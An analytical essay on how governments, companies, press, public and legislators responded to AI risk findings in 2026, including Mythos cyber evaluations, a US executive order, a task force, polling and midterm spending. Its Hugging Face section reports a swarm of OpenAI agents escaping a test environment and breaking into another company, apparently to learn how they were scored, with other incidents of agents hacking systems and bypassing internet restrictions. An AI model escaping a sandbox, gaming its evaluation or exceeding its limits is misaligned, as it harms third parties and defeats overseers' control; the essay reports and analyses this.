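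The sceptics were wrong about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of it. Many of the comparisons that showed the two models level used the weaker version of Mythos, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

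The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But these organisations had started spending far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. The start-up AISLE reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, heavily checked software that moves data between computers, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the AI tools the project had used before.

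The headline claim about thousands of flaws was therefore true but less remarkable than it sounded, and the less publicised claim about exploits held up well. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports similar uncertainty at the British institute, which had estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities doubled every eight months and in February that they did so every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend, but the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

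### Finance ministries and central banks

Financial officials reacted faster than anyone else in government. Within days of the announcement, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest Wall Street banks to discuss it. The following week, finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. They had expected to talk about government debt and war in the Middle East, but Mythos dominated the meetings, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us".

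Officials had little information. Newsbomb's *Το Mythos AI προκαλεί φόβο και σύγχυση στην παγκόσμια οικονομική ελίτ*, a Greek article that draws on Bloomberg, describes officials who did not know whether to expect emptied bank accounts or paralysed payment systems. It adds that the urgency of Bessent's meeting helped to raise the alarm abroad. Some officials were evidently reacting to each other's alarm as well as to the evidence.

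None of these officials was known for campaigning against AI. Their job is to prevent financial crises, and Mythos gave them a new possible cause to worry about. Their conclusions were also fairly cautious. Bailey warned that rules written too early might miss their target or hold back a useful technology, according to Mail.ru's *Финансисты назвали новую угрозу для мировой банковской системы*, a Russian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. The summary adds that executives at JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, BNY and Citigroup confirmed that they were testing the model, which was exposing many flaws to fix. The banks changed their software because of the finding, which is the plainest form of instrumental use.

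The language had grown stronger by June, when Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said that such models could "destroy the financial system", as quoted in *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* (Stan, 2026). The British institute's results could not support that claim, because it had tested undefended practice networks. In August, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) mentioned the risks of frontier AI alongside the more familiar danger of a sudden fall in the markets.

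### The order that Trump first refused to sign

The White House planned an executive order on AI and cybersecurity and invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. Trump cancelled the ceremony, saying he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Sacks, who had already stepped down as the president's AI adviser, reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted".

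Trump signed an order on 2 June, without a ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a leaked draft from May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable changes. The government could now examine a model for up to 30 days instead of 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The commerce secretary would also be consulted. The evidence about Mythos hardly changed in those twelve days, so it cannot explain why Trump rejected one version and accepted the other. The shorter period looks like a concession to the companies.

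Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber skills to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. WKNO's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and several other reports described this as 30 days before public release. The difference matters for a model like Mythos, because some partners had used it for several weeks before the public heard of it.

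The order rules out compulsory licensing and covers only cyber skills, although the government's testing centre had also been studying biological risks. Sanger and Volz noted in the *New York Times* article *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that the review did not apply to open models. According to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* (2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but feared that the NSA could use its discretion against companies the government disliked, such as Anthropic.

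Republicans in Congress adopted the finding with few qualifications. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) states that such models can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations "with minimal human input". That statement omits the British institute's caveat about defended networks.

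The White House finished the testing framework by early August and kept it confidential. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework. There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train models to pass and attackers could learn from the questions, but the reason for keeping the rules for taking part secret is less clear.

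### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its later technical report.

On 26 August OpenAI published its account, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their own reports. According to Fortune's summary of the reports, about 700 of 1,200 agents were involved. METR, which described its investigation as brief, judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them rather than to steal the answers.

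The accounts are firmer about what the agents did than about why they did it. OpenAI at first concluded only that its agents were the likely culprits, and METR qualified its judgement about motive with "seemed" and "primarily". As in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the models' written reasoning may not reveal their motives. The three accounts are also not fully independent, because METR and Redwood could hardly have studied the agents without OpenAI's records.

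Even so, this finding was much better supported than Anthropic's espionage report. The victim reported the attack first, the company responsible confirmed it despite the embarrassment, and two outside groups looked into it, so nobody had to take the attack itself on trust.

Some news reports dramatized the escape. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the agents had "secretly plotted" to escape, and Sanger and Volz wrote that they appeared to conspire to hide their tracks. The agents did coordinate, but this wording might lead a reader to think that they wanted freedom, when they were pursuing an objective that people had set for a test. Other reports understated the event. As late as November, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* described a single agent breaking out.

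Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had hacked into three companies' systems. Other breakouts became public, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on who is looking for them, and it may be a poor measure of whether such incidents are becoming more common.

### The calls to slow down

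In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Sanger and Volz describe what appears to be the same statement, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures, as a call for the industry to slow down. The original statement asked only for the means to slow down, which people could want without thinking it was time to use them.

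Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the leading laboratories were speeding ahead anyway. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the risk of mass extinction over the next ten years above 10 per cent. These statements are evidence of what well-informed people believe, but they include no new measurement, and nobody can check a figure like 10 per cent against past cases.

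On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking international cooperation, and said Anthropic would take the first step on its own. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over "the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His estimate goes well beyond the evidence of one break-in at one company, but people can check it when the 12 months are over. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until 2027, and Musk replied, "Dario is right."

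The companies had already paused some work briefly. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*), while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits.

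These decisions count as instrumental use because the companies changed their plans at some disadvantage to themselves. Such pauses can be short, however. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

### Responses side by side

The Korea Times and the Los Angeles Times reported most of the reactions in this table.

| Who | Response | What they already wanted |
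|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" and blamed a "conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China | Fast growth and a lead over China |
| David Sacks | Told worried companies to slow down by themselves and stop asking for regulation | Light regulation |
| Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser | Called for at least a "rudimentary framework" of regulation | A smaller federal bureaucracy |
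| Ron Wyden, Democratic senator | Said Trump neglected the problem because he thought AI billionaires were on his side | To keep state AI laws |
| John Thune, Republican leader of the Senate | Worked with Democrats on a bill about catastrophic risks | To keep his party united before an election |
| Mike Johnson, Republican speaker of the House | Rejected a moratorium because China would overtake the United States | To support Trump |
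| Chinese officials | The spy chief warned that AI could endanger Communist Party rule, while the foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering" | Party control and influence over global rules |

Bannon's response is the most informative because he wanted some regulation despite describing himself as an opponent of the administrative state. He also had another reason to want it, which was his distrust of the "cozy" relationship between AI companies and the White House. Wyden, a Democrat, made nearly the same complaint, and the newspaper counted more than $300 million in donations from the technology industry to groups supporting Trump.

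Trump was less consistent than his posts suggest. In the same posts he claimed that his administration had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and had stopped people like Amodei from doing harm, which suggests there was something to control. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that he told a technology conference in Los Angeles by phone that "the whole thing is a hoax", but also that "we have to be careful". Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had put him on speaker, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fears.

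Sacks reasonably pointed out that a company that thinks its unreleased models are too dangerous can slow down without permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic had just shown. But this does not answer Amodei's argument that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. Sacks opposed regulation in both 2025 and 2026, but his account of the companies' motives changed. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and in 2026 he said that AI companies feared lawsuits.

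Congress reacted late. Sanger and Volz reported that until September many lawmakers had thought of AI mainly in connection with unpopular data centres, and that Coxon's resignation jolted Democrats and some Republicans into making proposals. This is odd, because the attack in July was much stronger evidence than one man's resignation. Barack Obama urged Democrats to put AI at the centre of their agenda, and Hillary Clinton suggested a fast-moving commission. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed putting government auditors in AI laboratories and creating a federal "kill switch" for agents. It was doubtful whether Johnson would allow a vote.

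Sanger and Volz contrasted Washington's calm with Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" after the attacks of September 2001, which held that the government had to act on even a remote chance of nuclear terrorism. The comparison makes a weaker case for action than they intended, because similar reasoning helped lead the United States to invade Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

The Chinese government was also divided. Its spy chief treated AI as a threat to the party, while its diplomats presented American alarm as a threat to cooperation. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position. On the day the article appeared, after Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Beijing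 called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Another exchange was due by November. The agreement is hard to reconcile with the argument that competition with China rules out restraint, because the two governments evidently thought that some incidents would endanger both.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI signed a one-page agreement at the White House. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that they promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal tests, an outside auditor and a review by each company's board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It has no penalties or timetable. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

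The accord resembles Amodei's first proposal, which was for outside evaluation. But he wanted evaluators embedded in the companies, whereas an auditor may see only what a company chooses to show. Much depends on the terms of each audit, and the one-page accord has little room to set them out.

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Pentagon later renamed its AI office, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's programmes would continue unchanged.

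On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan, it had no legal authority and no budget. One of its other leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Stan writes that the investigation was about escaped agents, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so escaped agents cannot have been the original reason. Whatever the reason, including METR is worrying because it could make outside researchers more reluctant to publish their findings.

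The task force first met on 15 October. It chose to look at cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", and did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The third is closely related to loss of control, which Trump had called a hoax a month earlier. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says Clayton had 120 days to make recommendations, which would take the work into February 2027.

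The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science and technology advisers. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Sacks would lead it. The Insider's Russian-language article *Трамп назначил своих советников по ИИ, среди них Цукерберг, Брин и Хуанг* reports that the first appointments to the council included Zuckerberg, Huang, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen, but not Amodei. Most of the listed members are executives or investors, and Sacks and Zuckerberg had reportedly lobbied against the order in May. The members know the industry well, but readers will have reason to discount their report if it concludes that the risks are small, while a finding of serious risks will carry more weight than another warning from Anthropic.

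On 12 November the force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael of the Pentagon described progress on national standards for developers to report incidents. These would address a weakness in the evidence, since the public had learned of several breakouts late or by accident. But the administration had not made reporting compulsory, and a 2015 law protecting companies that share information about threats was due to lapse in December.

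The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its remit includes prosecuting misuse by foreign states and criminals, and advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". At the start of December, a commentator was still urging the White House to use its force to win the race, in *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (RealClearPolitics, 2026).

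### Stronger evidence or an approaching election?

The Trump administration accepted more testing and reporting, at least in principle, but imposed no binding duty on developers. Better evidence could explain the change, but so could worried voters, since the midterm elections were on 3 November.

Evidence explains officials' response in the spring better than politics does. Bessent called in the bankers almost seven months before the election, acting on a claim by a company that the administration had just labelled a security risk. Officials who judged findings by their source would have ignored it. Central bankers in London and Frankfurt, who did not answer to American voters, reacted in much the same way, though Bessent's meeting had influenced some of them. The June order also dealt with cyberattacks, the danger for which the evidence had improved most, and Trump signed it without an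 audience.

The White House's actions in the autumn fit the election better than the evidence. The strongest evidence arrived between mid-July and late August, and the White House did little in response beyond finishing a framework that it kept secret. It brokered the accord only after Coxon and Amodei had made AI risk a public issue, more through opinions and forecasts than new facts. The vote was then five weeks away, and data centres and AI had become volatile subjects. The accord and the force were highly visible and required little of the companies. By Boswell's indicators, this looks more like legitimising than instrumental use.

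Two things count against a purely electoral explanation. OpenAI's agents caused new incidents in September, so the evidence was still changing. The task force also kept meeting after the election to discuss legal protection for companies that report attacks, a subject of little interest to most voters. These meetings are only modest evidence of sincerity, because the Democrats had won both houses of Congress and the administration had a reason to act before the Democrats wrote their own rules. Officials may also have seen results from the secret tests that the public has not seen.

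The companies' influence explains the form of the measures better than either of those explanations. Trump dropped the May order after Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly objected, and later signed it with a shorter review. He brokered the accord 17 days after Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said they favoured pacing development. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that executives phoned the president when they disliked a proposed policy, and that the policy was then changed or dropped. If he is right, findings about AI influenced which dangers the White House discussed, but the companies that caused the incidents had a large say in the remedy.

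## How the press, the public and legislators took up AI risk

The White House's safety measures of autumn 2026 seemed to be partly a response to worried voters. Few voters read system cards or laboratory trials. Like many legislators, they hear about AI risk from journalists and campaigners, who may stress different points than the researchers did.

### Which risks the press covers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared coverage of AI in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They collected 31,252 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out 12,385 that reported some harm. They also used the model to sort the harms into seven categories from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that MIT researchers compiled from dozens of earlier lists. On a test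 sample of 300 harms, the model's sorting closely matched the authors' own.

Social, economic and environmental harms, such as growing inequality, appeared in 45 per cent of the South African articles, 37 per cent of the American ones and 25 per cent of the Israeli ones. Malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, got the least coverage in American outlets (31 per cent) and the most in Australian ones (39 per cent). Israeli and South African outlets covered discrimination the most. Allaham and colleagues plausibly suggest that the Middle East conflict and the legacy of apartheid might explain this, but they did not test the idea.

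They also compared 69 American outlets, using political ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. An article could fall into more than one category.

| Type of harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

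Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, which is surprising because it is usually a concern of the American left. The explanation is that the two groups covered different victims of unfair AI. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had shown the founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

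Coverage of unsafe or unreliable systems differed in a similar way. Left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets were more likely to mention extinction or loss of control. These are examples rather than counts of articles, but they suggest that fear of an AI catastrophe was not a left-wing theme before a Republican president called it a hoax.

The researchers could download fewer than a fifth of the articles they had links to, partly because of paywalls, so the sample probably underrepresents newspapers that charge readers. Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles. The percentages are shares of the articles that reported harm, so they don't measure how often each side wrote about harm.

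### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the university's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of a catastrophe, but participants were still much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses.

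This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. It does not fully address the critics' concerns, because they also care about how governments and funders divide their time and money, which an experiment on newspaper readers cannot measure.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say openly that they want to mobilise the public behind rules on AI. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. In their June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

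Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage most with things they can relate to their own lives. The message test shows which theme did best, but not why. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for their explanation because they accept that it changed public opinion. They reply that many viewers had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

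They believe the extinction risk is real, yet they recommend building support by appealing to other worries. This is an unusually candid case of selective adoption. The message may be true, since chatbots may well harm some children, but a law designed to address parents' fears might do little to prevent loss of control.

Experts disagree about existential risk, jobs and human relationships for different reasons. Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments about AI by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. The paired conclusions contradicted each other 82 per cent of the time on existential risk, 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on human relationships. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can permanently control superintelligent AI. He and Yann LeCun agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what current systems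 can do, but they differ over how quickly more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a mistake.

Values and definitions matter more in arguments about AI companions than in arguments about extinction. One guest did not dispute that artificial partners reduce measured loneliness, but questioned whether this is the good that people are looking for. New findings should therefore help more with extinction than with companionship, at least for listeners who have not made up their minds. An obvious weakness of the method is that about three-quarters of the guests' conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, which the software had to infer.

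### Did Americans divide by party?

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023. It was 50 per cent in 2025, when Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answer. Most of the rise therefore came around the time ChatGPT appeared, before nearly all the trials and incidents that experts later argued about.

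Polls on more specific questions show modest differences between the parties. The consultancy Penta Group put the gap at 11 to 14 percentage points in surveys by four organisations. It was 12 points on requiring a safety review before a company releases a new model, and 14 on worry about losing one's own job. Americans divide much more sharply over climate change and guns. The AI surveys asked different questions, so comparing them cannot show whether the gap is growing.

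An article on the psychology news site PsyPost gives a more pessimistic account, describing research in which voters' party predicted their views on regulating technology. Both accounts could be right, because party can help predict an opinion even when the two parties' views are fairly close. The wording of the question probably matters too. People in both parties give similar answers when asked how they feel about AI, but asking what the government should do about it brings in older disagreements about government.

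It is hard to say whether the escaped agents and other incidents of summer 2026 changed many minds. In the NBC exit poll that November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That figure is not directly comparable with Pew's 50 per cent, because Pew asked all adults about their feelings and let them choose "equally", whereas NBC asked voters to judge the effect on society. Data centres were also becoming less popular in the same months. Separating the two possible causes would require at least a poll that asked the same question before and after July, and would still be difficult.

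Party and ideology may not matter much everywhere. Wen and Chen, in *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, surveyed 502 people in Taiwan in February 2020 and found that political ideology had a limited effect on whether people saw benefits in AI. Their knowledge of AI and the science news they followed mattered more. However, nearly four-fifths of the participants had a university degree, and the survey predates ChatGPT by almost three years, so it may not describe Taiwan today.

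### How AI bills became partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff asked why early AI laws in American states often won votes from both parties, and what ended the cooperation. They proposed four possible triggers of party conflict: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who tries to influence them, and which existing policy area the bill belongs to. They tested this proposal against a survey of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and four laws passed between 2019 and 2022.

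In the survey, 65 per cent of legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Among Democrats, 76 per cent called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, as did 70 per cent of Republicans. The parties disagreed more about the remedy, with 67 per cent of Democrats but only 38 per cent of Republicans favouring formal government regulation.

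Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited to take the survey did so, and about 43 of those were Democrats. With so few people, a real difference between the parties could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The legislators who responded may also be unusually interested in AI.

The case studies are more convincing because they show politicians changing their votes as a proposal changed. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that helps judges decide on bail first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents denied. The Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement to show that the software was free from bias but kept the requirement to make its workings public, and the bill passed unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later,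 some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report the race of applicants, though another Republican supported it, arguing that the burden was light.

Two Colorado bills support the point about witnesses less clearly. Industry and civil rights groups argued over a 2021 bill on insurance pricing, no academics testified, and the bill passed on party lines. A 2022 bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes after six academics supported it. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may have helped, but the bills also concerned different industries and fears about AI, so the testimony may not explain the difference in votes.

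The study suggests that a vague statement of risk attracts wider support than a precise one. This helps explain why both parties can welcome a finding about "AI risk" but split once a bill specifies who is harmed or what a company must do. The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that both parties were active on state AI bills and differed only slightly over where the government should regulate.

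### What state committees left out

By 2025, 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 had published reports. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) scored how thoroughly each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, from 0 for no mention to 2 for a substantial discussion. Across the 18 states, government services scored 30 out of a possible 36 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No report mentioned any risk to agriculture.

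Migineishvili and colleagues then compared the reports with the 65 documents behind the AI Risk Repository. State committees and researchers paid similar attention to familiar problems such as misinformation, which appeared in 44 per cent of the state reports and 46 per cent of the research documents. The committees paid much less attention to catastrophic risks. Nearly half of the research documents discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, but none of the state reports did. Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm appeared in 57 per cent of the research documents and 13 per cent of the state reports.

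The study acknowledges that this comparison is lopsided, because the repository contains documents written to list risks. The committees had wider tasks, and 11 of the 18 listed economic growth among their purposes. A state official might reasonably leave the risk of losing control of AI to the federal government. The omission still matters, because legislators often lack technical staff and depend on such committees, though they do not always follow them. California published its report in 2023, and the next year its legislature passed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harms that the governor vetoed.

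### Briefing British parliamentarians

Between late 2024 and May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for ControlAI, which campaigns for rules on the most advanced AI systems. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. She reports that one in three agreed to support a public statement that AI poses a risk of extinction and that the most advanced systems need regulation.

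This is the campaign's own account. The politicians had agreed to meet a group that warns about AI, so the proportion would probably be lower among all parliamentarians. Supporting a statement is also easier for a politician than voting for a law that would burden companies.

García Martínez's account is useful mainly as a record of the evidence the campaign used. She found it better to begin with authority than with an argument, so she showed politicians the 2023 statement in which scientists and the heads of AI companies called extinction a global priority, and let them read the names. She also used an Apollo Research experiment on scheming by AI models, press cuttings, and a YouGov poll in which 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Such a proposal is easy to agree with, especially if the question mentions no drawbacks.

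She recommended citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report because it includes the risk of losing control of AI. Her talking points omit its statement that experts broadly agreed current systems lacked the capabilities for this to happen. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had used the report similarly in Munich, telling his audience that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Politicians who objected that company bosses were exaggerating to attract investors had a fair point, and she answered it by mentioning scientists and former employees with less to gain.

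Her success with extinction warnings seems to contradict Trippenbach and colleagues, who found that such messages were the least effective. But her listeners had up to 45 minutes and could ask questions, and an eminent person's signature may matter more to a politician who fears looking foolish. In both cases, the campaigners chose what to emphasise to suit their audience.

### The political committees

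The two largest AI networks in the 2026 midterms were groups of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wanted light federal rules, started in August 2025 with money from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First followed a few months later to support stricter rules, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million. Headlines about "Anthropic's super PAC" are only roughly right, because the company gave its own money, millions of dollars, to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it went toward elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

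The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. More than 40% of that went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, was running for Congress. According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost even though the group supporting him spent more.

After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Just before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He thinks this was because they had noticed how unpopular AI had become. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports a different explanation from Leading the Future, that money goes further in primaries because candidates are less well known.

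The networks argued publicly mainly about power, especially whether a federal law should override state ones. In the statements NDTV Profit quoted after the election, neither network mentioned a particular finding about AI risk. Public First's co-founder celebrated "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that a law would need 60 votes in the Senate.

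Some candidates used the warnings. Jon Ossoff, who won his Senate race in Georgia, said that tech titans "build bunkers" while warning that their own products might cause human extinction. He could attack the executives this way without establishing whether their warning was true.

### Did AI decide the midterms?

Several commentators attributed the Democrats' victory partly to the issue of AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) said that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) called the result a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. It named winners in Texas and Ohio who had campaigned on unease about data centres, but also mentioned "strong national headwinds" against the Republicans. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway.

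The committees' election results are inconclusive. Leading the Future could claim that at least 41 of its 48 congressional candidates had won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. It did badly in riskier races. Despite more than $4 million in support from groups linked to the AI industry, Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, wrote that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. That is hard to reconcile with Leading the Future's record unless Stan was referring mainly to the riskier races.

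White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine defeats for crypto and AI money in the first 12 competitive races to be called. AI's part is hard to judge because the count combines the two industries, and Fairshake, the main crypto committee, spent $166 million, more than both AI networks together.

A better test compares candidates from different parties who had the same backer. If voters were mainly rewarding support for AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done well too. UA.News reports that several of them lost, while Public First's Democrats had more success. Leading the Future's Democratic arm supported Jared Moskowitz of Florida, who held a closely fought seat. Party seems to explain these results better than AI policy does, though there were few races and most voters probably did not know who paid for the advertisements.

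Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, describes exit polling in which 56 per cent of respondents called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Before the vote, however, the newsletter HR NEWS wrote in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that polls showed the public was wary of AI but did not yet rank it high among the deciding issues. Opinion may have shifted in the final days, but the way the questions were asked probably explains more of the difference. People asked directly about AI can easily call it a major factor, but they might rank it well below prices or health care in a list of issues.

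The clearest evidence of voters' views comes from the 43 cities that voted to restrict data centres, because those votes were about data centres rather than a party. But residents often object to higher electricity bills, which have little to do with whether an AI model can escape from a test or help a terrorist. The votes are therefore better evidence of many people's dislike of data centres than of their beliefs about AI models.

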